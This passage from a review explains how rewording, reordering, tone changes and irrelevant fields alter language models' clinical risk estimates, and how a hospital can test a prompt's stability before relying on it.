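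Recasting the question and switching to everyday language changed the models' answers most often, while abbreviations and the passive voice rarely changed them. Medical training made some models more consistent and others less so. Compressing a model to save memory, as a hospital might do to run it on its own computers, sometimes made its answers less consistent. For example, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters changed its answer for 3% of the rewordings in one collection at full precision and for 7% after compression.

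All sixteen models are small. Larger ones are probably steadier, but this study can't show by how much.

### Changing the tone

A patient's story can sound calmer or more alarmed without any change in its facts. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested such changes in tone on written cases from four collections, including patients' Reddit posts. For each case, five models and a panel of physicians decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a doctor in person, and needed a test or referral.

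GPT-4o produced up to four variants of each case. Two changed the patient's sex or removed any sign of it, after the researchers had excluded cases in which sex was medically relevant. The other two made the description either more colourful or more hesitant and anxious. Each model answered three times, and the researchers used the majority answer to reduce random variation.

On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, slightly more than the individual physicians did (90.5%). The colourful tone lowered its agreement by 10 percentage points and that of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by 16. MedGemma's agreement fell by at most 3.6 points under any change, though its baseline was the lowest of the five models.

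A rewrite might have altered something medically important, in which case a changed answer would be correct. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same after the rewrite. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across the four kinds of rewrite.

| | See a doctor in person | Test or referral | All three decisions |
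|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.5 | −3.4 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −6.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −16.3 | −15.6 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −12.5 | −19.5 | −14.2 |

The physicians' row looks steady partly because the filter removed every case where their majority answer had changed, so the comparison between doctors and models isn't fair. The models' rows are still informative because the filter did not depend on the models' answers. They probably understate the instability, since an answer that changes from wrong to right cancels out one that changes from right to wrong. A net loss of 3.6 points means that at least 3.6% of answers changed, and the true share could be several times higher.

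The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites tended to increase these recommendations. Wording that conveys worry could raise a risk estimate in the same way.

### How far the free-text results apply to coded records

In the exam and triage experiments, each case was reworded separately. A template program uses the same wording for everybody, so two men with the same eight values always get the same text. Wording then matters when somebody edits the template, which changes every patient's prompt at once. If all the estimates move by a similar amount, patients keep their ranking and the clinic can recalibrate. Zhan's results for liver and pancreatic cancer are a reason to check whether the estimates do move by a similar amount.

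Generated narratives are much closer to the exam and triage experiments, because a language model chooses new words for each patient. It may write that one man "continues to smoke" and that another, with the same database code, "is a current smoker". This variation adds an error that differs from patient to patient, which recalibration cannot remove. The same is true of doctors' notes. The free-text results are therefore a serious warning about narratives and notes, but a weaker one about lists and template sentences.

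### Changing the order

In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, Bateni and Abdolali (2026) tested how the order of information affects predictions, using coded records of children with suspected appendicitis at hospitals in Regensburg and Düsseldorf. A program put each record into fixed first-person sentences, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rewrote them to sound natural. The researchers then swapped the two halves of the program's text and had Llama rewrite it again. They gave each version to language models and asked whether the child had appendicitis.

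| Model | Regensburg: accuracy before and after | Answers changed | Düsseldorf: accuracy before and after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% → 62.4% | at least 12% | 70.8% → 79.7% | at least 16% |
| o3-pro | 75.2% → 51.5% | at least 24% | 72.4% → 79.4% | at least 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3% → 58.4% | at least 16% | 70.4% → 76.1% | at least 16% |
| MedGemma 4B | 73.8% → 51.5% | at least 22% | 64.8% → 70.1% | at least 9% |
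| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3% → 47.5% | at least 19% | 70.8% → 72.1% | at least 7% |

(The table leaves out a sixth, much older model that answered "appendicitis" for almost everyone.)

The "at least" figures follow from the published counts. In Regensburg, GPT-5.5 correctly identified 69 children with appendicitis before the swap and 67 after it. It wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 34 children before the swap and 57 after it. At least 2 + 23 = 25 of the 202 children therefore received a different answer.

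After the swap, GPT-5.5, o3-pro and Claude Opus 4.7 all answered "appendicitis" more often in both cities. Accuracy rose in Düsseldorf, where 76% of the children had appendicitis, so the extra positive answers were usually right. It fell in Regensburg, where only 43% had it. Accuracy alone would suggest that the new order helped in Düsseldorf, but it changed each model's diagnosis for at least one child in seven.

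In Regensburg, the swap also made the models worse at distinguishing children with appendicitis from those without it. Before the swap, o3-pro diagnosed appendicitis in 92% of the children who had it and 37% of those who didn't. Afterwards, it did so in 78% and 68%. The Düsseldorf results show no comparable drop, and Bateni and Abdolali don't explain the difference.

Order may not be the only cause, because Llama rewrote the swapped text from scratch, which also changed the wording and perhaps some facts. When Bateni and Abdolali checked 31 rewritten Regensburg texts against the records, 17 had at least one error. Their printed example gives a child "7.7 white blood cells per microliter", which is a thousand times too few. Most of the facts must have survived, though, because a trained model using values extracted from the swapped texts still got 81% of the Regensburg children right, down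 from 85% before the swap. Bateni and Abdolali also don't report how often the answers changed when a model read the same text twice. Shuffling the lines of a program-written list would be a cleaner test, because only the order would change.

Order can matter even more when a model receives the facts in stages. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), models saw clinical evidence step by step and chose when to commit to a diagnosis. Reordering the early evidence changed 29% to 53% of the final outcomes, although the models' beliefs were similar once they had seen enough evidence. This effect mostly concerns when a model decides to answer, which isn't an issue when a single prompt contains the whole record.

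### Telling the model to ignore the order

One remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt saying that the order means nothing. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) tried this in *Robustness is Important*, on a task with no medical content. They generated rows of ten numbers, each with an outcome equal to a weighted sum of the numbers plus a little noise. They then gave GPT-4o-mini 10, 20 or 500 solved examples and asked it to predict the outcome for new rows. Reversing the order of the examples should make no difference, because the rule that generates the outcomes stays the same.

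| Average error | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.875 | 0.772 | 0.783 |
| Reversed order | 1.480 | 1.019 | 0.798 |
| Reversed, and told that the order is arbitrary | 1.261 | 0.890 | 0.828 |

With ten examples, reversing them raised the error by 69%, to nearly the 1.587 from always guessing the average. The extra sentence cut that increase to 44%. With 20 examples, it cut the increase from 32% to 15%, but with 500 the increase was larger with the sentence (6%) than without it (2%).

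The instruction removed a third to a half of the effect of reordering in the two cases where that effect was substantial, but it didn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues call it clearly ineffective, which is a little too strong. They report no test of the instruction with the original order, so it may have changed the predictions for reasons unrelated to order.

The result applies most directly to prompts that include example patients with known outcomes. Shuffling the ten columns, which is closer to reordering a patient's fields, changed GPT-4o-mini's average error by 0.1% to 12%. Renaming the columns (for example, from "X0" to "First_Variable") changed it by up to 82%, though these names had no medical meaning, unlike a clinic's field names.

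The group also examined attention in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and found that it attended more to examples at the start and end of the prompt than to those in the middle. Within each example, it also attended more to the first and last columns, regardless of which columns they were. This is a plausible explanation for order effects, but it has not been proven. If the same pattern holds for patient records, fields in the middle of a long list may have too little influence on the prediction.

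### Adding irrelevant fields

Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested how irrelevant information in a structured profile affects predicted risk. They invented 50 patients with 15 relevant fields each, such as age, current diagnosis and hours of sleep, then added up to 50 irrelevant fields in random batches of five, such as eye colour, favourite season and preferred grocery store. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini scored each version for the risk of psychiatric hospitalization. Each model scored every version five times with each of four prompts, for a total of 44,000 requests.

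In the results table, as irrelevant fields accumulated, the scores moved further from their starting point in eight of the 16 combinations of model and prompt at the study's own corrected significance level. These were all four prompts for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama and one for Claude, with none for Gemini. The abstract nonetheless reports a significant increase in risk and variability across all models and prompts. The paper mostly reports p-values, which are little help in judging whether a shift would move a patient across a threshold.

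Panda and colleagues also found that the first five irrelevant fields caused the largest single shift, and conclude that even a little extraneous information can make a model unreliable. But they measured the absolute difference from the original score, which is zero by definition before any field is added and above zero afterwards even if the model only varies at random. If single answers have a standard deviation of 4 points, two averages of five answers will differ by about 2 points on average with no change to the prompt at all. Comparing the original profile with a second run of itself would have shown how much of the first jump was noise. (Liu and colleagues did run this control, and nearly all their effects were larger than the random variation.)

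The models' explanations are more worrying. In some answers, drinking coffee lowered the risk by 0.1, being bilingual lowered it by 0.5, and having a driver's licence raised it by 0.5, supposedly as a "potential barrier to accessing care". Two of the prompts required the fields' contributions to add up exactly to the score, which encourages a model to give every field some weight. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the stated weights may not be what produced the score.

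The four prompts had different framings: neutral, logical, focused on human impact, and in the role of a clinical expert. The logical framing changed how far the scores moved from their starting point, clearly in Claude and Gemini and marginally in the other two models. It also changed how that movement developed as more fields were added, but only in Claude and GPT-4o mini. Scores were steadiest overall under the expert framing. The prompts differed in more than tone, however. The logical prompt, for instance, also told the model to ignore population-level risk, which is a different task. Because the researchers compared each score with the original score under the same prompt, the analysis doesn't show how far the framing itself moved the estimates.

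Some of the "irrelevant" fields, such as exercise and relationship status, could matter in psychiatry, so it isn't necessarily a mistake for the prediction to change with them. A clinic working from a database can easily have a program leave out every field that nobody has a medical reason to include.

### Describing the patient's social circumstances

An early experiment showed that a hint about wealth could strongly change a risk estimate. In 2023, researchers gave ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version of 9 May) the values of 500 synthetic patients and asked for their Pooled Cohort Equations scores. Its answers had a correlation of 0.46 with the true scores and were consistently too low. Han and colleagues' later study of GPT-4 found a correlation of 0.88 with the same equations and estimates that were too high, so the older result is weak evidence about later models. When the 2023 researchers repeated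 the request five times for another 100 patients, the scores differed significantly from round to round.

They then asked ChatGPT to update its scores for 50 patients on the assumption that the patients came from a safety-net clinic, and the scores went up. When told to assume a clinic in an affluent suburb instead, ChatGPT gave far lower scores. Both changes were wrong answers to the question asked, since the equations don't include the clinic as an input. Small changes in those directions might have been reasonable as estimates of real risk, but ChatGPT gave no adjustment factor or other basis for the amounts.

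The design made a change likely, because anyone asked to update a figure in light of new information will tend to assume that the information matters. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses a better method. It presents each written case once without any social context and then again with one added phrase, such as one saying that the patient is uninsured or needs an interpreter. The symptoms and vital signs stay the same, and nobody asks the model to revise an earlier answer.

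Chan and Kwek (2025), in *Uncovering bias and variability in how large language models attribute cardiovascular risk*, asked GPT-4o mini short questions like those a member of the public might type, three times each. Some questions compared the cardiovascular risk of two groups, with and without a further risk factor. Adding the risk factor changed the answer about sex in two of six topics. The model rated men at higher risk than women, but rated them equal when the question mentioned depression. In a question about stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat, mentioning smoking changed the majority answer from "the same" to "men". The model always rated Black or South Asian patients at higher risk than white ones, with or without the added risk factor.

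Chan and Kwek treat both patterns as signs of possible bias, but a changed answer can be correct here. They cite evidence that depression raises cardiovascular risk more in women than in men, which is a good reason for the gap to narrow. The smoking result is based on two answers out of three. A constant answer doesn't show that a model is right either. Average risk does differ between ethnic groups, but the model only had to answer "higher", and it gave that answer whatever else the question contained.

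The questions in that study mention one or two risk factors and no blood pressure, so the model has little to go on except a group average. A full record should leave less room for stereotypes because it includes the patient's own measurements. Social hints can still get into the prompt by accident. If the invented man's prompt opens with a letterhead copied from the clinic's system, the clinic's name and address may affect his estimate.

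## Testing a prompt before relying on it

A hospital can run a perturbation test on its own prompt using the records of a few hundred former patients whose outcomes it knows. The team sends each wording of each record to the model several times and compares the answers with each other and with what happened to the patients.

### Setting up the comparison

The team should keep everything except the wording fixed, including the dated version of the model, the temperature, the reasoning setting, the question, the threshold and the program that reads the number out of the reply. It should also divide its patients at random into a development group, for choosing and correcting the prompt, and a test group that nobody uses until the end.

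*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on grading language learners' writing with language models, recommends testing six to ten wordings of a prompt and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent before data collection. The test will exaggerate instability if the wordings change the task and hide it if they are almost identical. Kishore would also vary the output format, but *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) keeps the answer format, reasoning level and scoring method constant. Keeping these constant is better for risk estimates, because asking for a word instead of a percentage changes the calibration.

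Clinicians should check that the different wordings of a patient record state the same facts. For example, "hypertension" and "takes blood-pressure medication" are not equivalent. A program should produce all the wordings from the same database row, so that the values can't differ.

### One patient in five renderings

Suppose the team sends the invented man's record to a model in five renderings, five times each, and averages the answers for each rendering.

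| Rendering | Average stated risk | Above 20%? |
|---|---|---|
| List, age first | 12% | No |
| List, smoking first | 15% | No |
| Template sentences | 18% | No |
| Template sentences in a different order | 21% | Yes |
| JSON | 24% | Yes |

The mean is 18% and the standard deviation is 4.7 percentage points. Five renderings make ten pairs, and in six of those pairs (2 × 3), one rendering puts him above the threshold and the other below, so his flip rate is 60%. This is the highest possible rate with five renderings, since a split of one against four would give 40%.

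Part of the spread comes from the model's randomness. If repeated answers to the same text have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of five answers has a variance of 9/5 = 1.8. The variance between the renderings is 22.5, so the wording accounts for about 20.7, a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Sending each rendering to the model more times would hardly narrow the gap between 12% and 24%.

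The team could not have made this calculation if it had sent each rendering only once. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive models are to prompts, describes its estimate of the prompt's effect as an upper bound because the estimate can include run-to-run variation. Such variation accounted for 10% to 34% of the variance in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), depending on the measure.

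### Separating the sources of variation

One patient's answers can't show whether a rendering raises everyone's risk or only his. For that, the team needs the whole cohort and a simple model of each answer:

$$y_{ijr} = \mu + P_i + W_j + (PW)_{ij} + e_{ijr}$$

y is the risk stated for patient i with rendering j on run r, and μ is the overall average. P is how far the patient differs from that average, and W is how far the rendering shifts the stated risk for all patients. PW is the rendering's extra effect on this particular patient, and e is the run-to-run variation. Standard statistical software can estimate the variance of each term with a mixed-effects model, and Kishore prints the code for a version that also includes several language models.

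The terms need different remedies. Recalibration corrects W, more runs reduce e, and averaging several renderings reduces PW.

Suppose the cohort's average risk under the five renderings is 9%, 11.5%, 14%, 16.5% and 19%. The invented man is then always 3 to 5 points above average. Subtracting each rendering's shift puts him between 17% and 19%, below the threshold every time. But if the cohort's average were 14% under all five renderings, the spread would be specific to him and no general correction would help.

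Kishore's simulated example shows why a team should vary the prompt as well as repeat it. Three models graded 120 texts, using four prompts and running each prompt five times. Repeated runs of the same prompt and model agreed closely, with reliability scores between 0.91 and 0.94 out of 1. When differences between prompts and models also counted as error, the reliability of a single score fell to 0.74. Five runs of one prompt raised it to 0.78, while one run of each of four prompts raised it to 0.84. Because the data are simulated, they illustrate the arithmetic but don't show how large the effects are in real models.

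It therefore makes sense for a clinic using one model to use most of its test requests to cover more renderings and patients. Testing six renderings of each of 500 patients' records, with three runs per rendering, would take 9,000 requests.

### Comparing the flip rate with plain repetition

Some patients cross the threshold from one run to the next even when the text stays the same. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, call the rate at which this happens the instability floor. They ran clinical agents, which work through triage, tests and prescribing in steps, on 16 invented cases up to ten times each. The main model made a different decision in 8.7% of the paired runs. An earlier attempt with only four cases gave 13.6% for that model, a figure the researchers call misleading. Rates for six models ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A single risk question may give steadier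 results, because early differences in an agent's work carry over into later steps.

It is tempting to conclude that wording doesn't matter if the flip rate between two renderings is no higher than the floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is wrong. Their formula concerns demographic descriptions, but it works equally well for wording. Let p be the chance that a single run puts a patient above the threshold. Two runs of the same text then disagree with probability f = 2p(1 − p). For renderings A and B:

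$$\text{expected flip rate} = \frac{f_A + f_B}{2} + (p_A - p_B)^2$$

If rendering A puts a patient above the threshold in 40% of runs and rendering B does so in 60%, two runs of the same rendering are expected to disagree 48% of the time (the floor), and a run of A is expected to disagree with a run of B 52% of the time. The 20-point difference in the chance of being classed as high risk raises the flip rate only four points above the floor, which is easy to miss.

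The direction of the flips is more informative. If the wording has no effect, about as many patients should move up as down. The exact McNemar test checks whether the split is more uneven than chance would produce. If 80 patients changed category, 60 moving up and 20 down would be strong evidence of an effect.

### Reporting the results

The team should report AUROC, calibration error and the number of patients above the threshold for each rendering, as well as the flip rate between renderings. The first three measures can stay the same even when the flip rate is very high.

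| Group (100 people each) | Had the event | Risk from rendering A | Risk from rendering B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20 | 18% | 22% |
| 3 | 20 | 22% | 18% |
| 4 | 35 | 35% | 35% |
| **AUROC** | | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| **ECE** | | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **People above 20%** | | 200 | 200 |

Groups 2 and 3 swap sides of the threshold, so 200 of the 400 patients cross it, a flip rate of 50%. The McNemar test would also find no difference, because 100 patients move up and 100 move down. Only repeated runs would show that the same patients move every time.

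Real models also give steadier totals than individual answers. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) tested whether models account for mutations that make a cancer resistant to a drug. Three runs of the same cases gave the same answer for only 75.6% to 88.8% of them, depending on the model, while the overall rates varied less. Those rates also changed with the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o endorsed 51.9% to 61.2% of the resistance cases, depending on which of three templates it received.

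A flip rate also depends on how many patients are near the threshold. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), a study of medical allocation decisions, the largest shift in probabilities for any model and added fact was in DeepSeek V4 Flash, but it changed only 19% of that model's decisions. Many of its answers started too far from the 50% threshold to cross it. The team should therefore also report the average change in probability, in percentage points.

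All these results should be broken down by patient group, such as sex, age band and whether the record has gaps. Panda and colleagues did not check whether the instability in their psychiatric risk scores affected all patients equally, and they recommend that later studies do so. Estimates for small groups are uncertain. If the prediction flips for 4 of 50 patients, the observed rate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 19%.

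Differences between patient groups also need to be compared with the model's ordinary variation. Young and Matthews (2026) did this in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* by giving models the same cases with only the patient's race and sex changed. In the larger of their two studies, which covered 17 models in 24 configurations, none of 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. The differences between configurations were much larger. One configuration gave the same reference patient the high opioid dose in 6% of responses, and another did so in 93%. It is safest to test the exact configuration the clinic will use.

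### Surrogate modelling

The tests so far show how much the answers vary but not what determines them. One way to find out is surrogate modelling, which approximates a complicated system with a simple one that people can inspect. Here, the simple system is a formula that imitates a language model's answers.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, apply surrogate modeling to ten-year cardiovascular risk. Several of them also worked on the 2024 study of GPT-4 and UK Biobank. They invented 20,000 people by drawing values for 20 risk factors at random and wrote each person out as text. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for each person's risk ten times, then fitted a linear regression to each model's 200,000 answers. Each coefficient is the number of percentage points a risk factor adds to the model's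 stated risk when the other factors stay the same.

| Change | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years older | +7.8 | +6.3 | +6.2 |
| Male | +6.2 | +3.1 | +2.9 |
| Diabetes | +14.6 | +8.3 | +4.9 |
| Current smoker, not a non-smoker | +5.4 | +6.1 | +2.6 |
| Chronic kidney disease | +12.4 | +5.0 | +5.3 |
| Systolic pressure 10 mmHg higher | +0.8 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| Waist-hip ratio 0.1 higher | +0.04 | +0.39 | −0.03 |

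The paper highlights the waist-hip ratio, to which Claude gave 9.3 times as much weight as GPT-4, and Gemini's negative weight for uric acid, which actually goes with higher risk. Both effects are tiny. A patient whose uric acid is 5 mg/dL higher would lose about 0.2 points in Gemini's estimate. The gap for diabetes is much more important, because it could move a patient by ten points depending on which model the clinic uses. (All three models are at least two years old, so the weights don't describe current ones.)

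The researchers also fitted formulas to the answers GPT-4 gave when the prompt contained fewer fields. One of these formulas uses only the eight fields in the invented man's row and gives him a risk of 38%. The table compares it with the Pooled Cohort Equations, again assuming he is white.

| Change to his record | Pooled Cohort Equations | GPT-4's formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 38% |
| Non-smoker | −9 points | −9 points |
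| Has diabetes | +17 | +11 |
| Woman | −9 | −14 |
| Ten years older | +10 | +9 |
| Systolic pressure 158 instead of 148 | +2.5 | +1.4 |

GPT-4 seems to have given smoking and age about as much weight as the equations do for this man, but less to blood pressure and diabetes and more to sex. Being male added 13.5 points with eight fields but 6.2 with all 20. The researchers drew most of the fields independently, so correlations among the invented people can't explain this change. GPT-4 apparently relied more on sex when it had less information about the person. The weight labeled "anti-hypertensive treatment" seems to be for the word "hypertension", since that is what the example prompt contains.

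On 357,113 UK Biobank participants, the three 20-field formulas had C statistics of 0.732 to 0.740, slightly above the Pooled Cohort Equations at 0.727. The extra fields explain the advantage, because GPT-4's eight-field formula reached only 0.724. The three 20-field formulas ranked participants about equally well, but GPT-4's predicted an average risk of 13.7%, more than double the actual event rate of 6.4%. Claude's averaged 11.8% and Gemini's 7.9%.

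These three linear formulas are rough summaries that explained 68% to 88% of the variation in the models' answers, and they can give impossible results for people at low risk. GPT-4's formula gives a risk of about −7% for a healthy 45-year-old non-smoking woman with a systolic pressure of 120. The researchers show one prompt for this experiment and report no comparison of wordings, though they consider the method largely independent of prompt wording. A hospital team should fit a formula for each rendering and compare the weights. If being a smoker adds nine points in the list and four in the sentences, the team has found a specific reason for the flips.

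### Checking the direction of the answers

A formula describes the average patient, so it can miss individual cases in which the model's answer changes in the wrong direction. A direction check finds these cases by changing one value at a time in real records, as Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues did with intensive-care notes. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) checks a trained bladder-cancer model by moving each feature to the next-worse value in the data and counting the cases in which the predicted risk of recurrence falls. *Vital Trace* (2026) tests the opposite direction, for example by raising a dangerously low blood pressure to a safe level and checking that the predicted risk falls.

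The team could send the model four versions of the invented man's record, with systolic pressures of 138, 148, 158 and 168. The Pooled Cohort Equations give risks of 20%, 23%, 25% and 28%. The model's answers don't have to match these figures, but they should not fall as the pressure rises. Similar checks could use higher total cholesterol, lower HDL and smoking.

Small drops may be chance. With five runs per version and a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 1.9 points, so a drop from 18% to 17% is weak evidence of a real change. A drop that recurs in most renderings is a real fault. The bladder cancer study similarly ran its check on 50 different splits of the data and separated one-off violations from those that recurred every time.

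Clinicians should write down beforehand which way they expect the risk to move, including exceptions such as low blood pressure in intensive care. Predictions that stay the same also need checking. If the model predicts a 20% risk at blood pressures of both 138 and 168, the prediction hasn't moved in the wrong direction, but the model is barely using blood pressure.

### Mistakes that make a prompt look better than it is

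Public datasets are a risky test because a language model may have read them in training, including the outcomes. Han and colleagues call this an "open-book scenario", in which the answers reflect memory instead of general knowledge, and cite it as a reason for using invented people. The diabetes and heart disease tables used in many published comparisons have been free to download for years. To check for memorisation, a team can give the model the first few fields of a public record and ask for the rest. An exact completion is strong evidence of memorisation, but a failure doesn't rule it out. Records that have never left the hospital are a much better test.

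Choosing the best wording on the test patients also inflates the result. Suppose five wordings are equally good and the measured AUROC of each has an independent random error of about 0.02. The one with the highest AUROC will look about 0.02 better than it is. The errors are usually smaller when all the wordings are tested on the same patients, but the bias remains. Han and colleagues chose a temperature of 0 partly because it gave the best results in UK Biobank, which they then used for evaluation, much as the 2024 study tuned on people it later tested. The choice made almost no difference to how well the model ranked patients, as the C statistic was 0.736 at every temperature. But the average predicted risk rose from 13.7% at temperature 0 to 15.1% at 1.0, so the choice did make the calibration look better. The development group is for making such choices and for fitting any recalibration.

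Discarding malformed answers can hide failures. In the same experiment, 99.84% of GPT-4's answers had the requested format at temperature 0 and 99.10% at 1.0, which means about 300 and 1,800 unusable answers per 200,000. This loss is small, but it could be large with a weaker model or a longer prompt, and it might mostly affect the sickest patients, whose records are longest. Leaving them out would change the cohort as well as the score. Retries can also hide failures. Bellibatlu and colleagues let their smaller models try again after a malformed answer but, as they acknowledge, did not log how often this happened. The best practice is to save every reply before extracting the number, as Young and Matthews did, and to report the failure rate for each rendering and patient group.

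Test results can go out of date if the provider updates the model without notice. Kuo's group could not pin the version of ChatGPT they used in their work on brain haemorrhages, and even a model with a fixed name may not behave the same way over time. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent 400 requests to a hosted copy of the open model gpt-oss-20b, the service returned 48 different system fingerprints, which are codes for the configuration behind each answer. The model's answers were inconsistent in 22 of 960 comparisons, even at temperature 0. At the same setting, three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer were always consistent.

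A hospital that runs an open-weight model itself can keep the same model files for as long as it likes. If an outside provider hosts the model, the hospital should rerun a fixed set of perhaps 100 patients every month and compare the answers with the saved ones. If more patients cross the risk threshold than in the original repeated runs, or the average risk has changed, the team should repeat the full test and recalibrate.

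### What the reporting guideline asks for

TRIPOD-LLM is a checklist for published studies that use language models in medicine, with 19 main items and 50 subitems. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, adapted it from an older guideline for prediction models. Two subitems deal directly with prompts. Researchers should describe how they designed and selected their prompts, and which data they used to develop them. Reporting the data would let readers see whether a team chose its wording using the test patients.

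Other items cover most of the setup described here:

- the model's name, version and last date of training
- the settings, such as temperature and seed, and the consistency of the outputs
- how the researchers calculated probabilities and chose thresholds
- the handling of missing data
- the date on which they ran a closed model
- the dates of the oldest and newest text in the development and evaluation data, which help a reader judge whether the model could have seen the test cases

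The checklist doesn't specifically include the full text of the prompt, several equivalent wordings or a flip rate. A study could describe its prompt design carefully and still test only one wording. Reviewers of risk-prediction studies should ask for all three.

Many studies fail to report even the basic items. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of 31 studies of cancer treatment meetings, found that only 3 fully reported settings such as temperature, while 23 gave enough detail to reproduce the prompts. None of the eight studies reviewed in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* printed its prompts in full, and only one referred to TRIPOD-LLM.

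## When a calculator or a trained model should produce the number

A team that has tested its prompt knows how steady the answers are, but it still has to decide whether the language model should produce the number in the first place. If the clinic holds the invented man as a row of eight codes, a short program can put them straight into a calculator, and no language model is necessary. Suppose, though, that his values exist only in a doctor's note:

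> 58M, in re BP. Still on 15 a day. 148/86 on ramipril. Bloods last month: chol 5.9, HDL 1.1, HbA1c 38 so not diabetic.

Somebody or something has to read that note, and there are three ways to get from it to a risk.

| Arrangement | What the language model returns | What produces the number | What the clinic needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | A percentage | The language model | Past outcomes, to correct the percentages |
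| Extraction plus calculator | Age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and both cholesterols | A published equation such as SCORE2 | A calculator validated for this event and population |
| Extraction plus trained model | Whatever fields the trained model uses | A model such as XGBoost | Past outcomes, to train the model |

SCORE2 gives this man a ten-year risk of 10.1% if he lives in Belgium, which it classifies as a low-risk country. The European high-risk band starts at 10%, so his case is a good test of whether small errors matter.

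### Reading the note and calculating the score

*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* tested eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 30 invented outpatient notes. A cardiologist wrote the notes in Portuguese and translated them into English, and three others agreed on whether each patient was at low to moderate, high or very high risk. The models had to extract the risk factors, decide whether SCORE2 applied, state the ten-year risk and choose a category. The prompt didn't include the equation or the cut-offs, so the models had to rely on their training for them.

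Every model extracted traditional risk factors such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol with an F1 score between 0.97 and 0.99. Smoking had the lowest score of the six SCORE2 inputs, at 0.94, perhaps because doctors may record it indirectly, as in "still on 15 a day".

The models did much worse at assigning the final risk categories. The study measured agreement with the experts by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises an error of two categories more than an error of one. GPT-4o did best at 0.69 and GPT-5 Nano worst at 0.40. Ten of the eleven models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it. Results did not differ significantly between Portuguese and English notes.

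These results are respectable compared with those of eight doctors who rated the same notes. The doctors had a pooled kappa of 0.52, and individual doctors ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. According to the paper's text, five models equalled or beat the doctors, but its results table lists eight at 0.52 or above. However, six of the models confused the lowest category with the highest at least once, which no doctor did. The confidence intervals are also very wide, from 0.44 to 0.84 for GPT-4o, so the order of the models means little.

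For the 20 patients for whom SCORE2 is valid, the researchers then entered the values each model had extracted into a spreadsheet with the SCORE2 equation and applied the cut-offs by rule. The table shows six of the eleven models.

| Model | Average error in the stated risk (percentage points) | Kappa, model's own category | Kappa, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
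| GPT-5 | 1.9 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.3 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Grok-3 | 1.9 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.2 | 0.15 | 0.87 |

Recalculation helped every model, and the weakest models gained most because they had extracted the values about as well as the strongest. Even the smallest average error in the table, if it were an underestimate as the errors usually were, would lower the invented man's estimate from 10.1% to below 10%.

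Some models also chose a category that contradicted their own percentage. GPT-4o did this for a quarter of the eligible notes. The paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's category matched its percentage in only 15 of 40 answers, but the model gave a percentage in only 18 of them, so most of the mismatches are probably answers without a percentage.

The recalculated kappas aren't comparable with the headline 0.69, which covers all 30 notes. They also slightly overstate performance, because the experts had already selected the patients for whom SCORE2 is valid. A clinic has to make that selection too, excluding people with existing heart disease, diabetes, chronic kidney disease or inherited high cholesterol. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly withheld SCORE2 from 55% of eligible patients, and Gemini 2.0 Flash used it for 15% of ineligible patients. A program can also apply this eligibility rule if the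 model extracts the diagnoses.

Extraction was less reliable for twelve additional factors, such as sleep apnoea and obesity, with F1 scores between 0.58 and 0.82. However, several of these appeared in only one or two notes. The notes were also tidier than real ones, which contain abbreviations, contradictions and text copied from earlier visits.

### Real discharge letters

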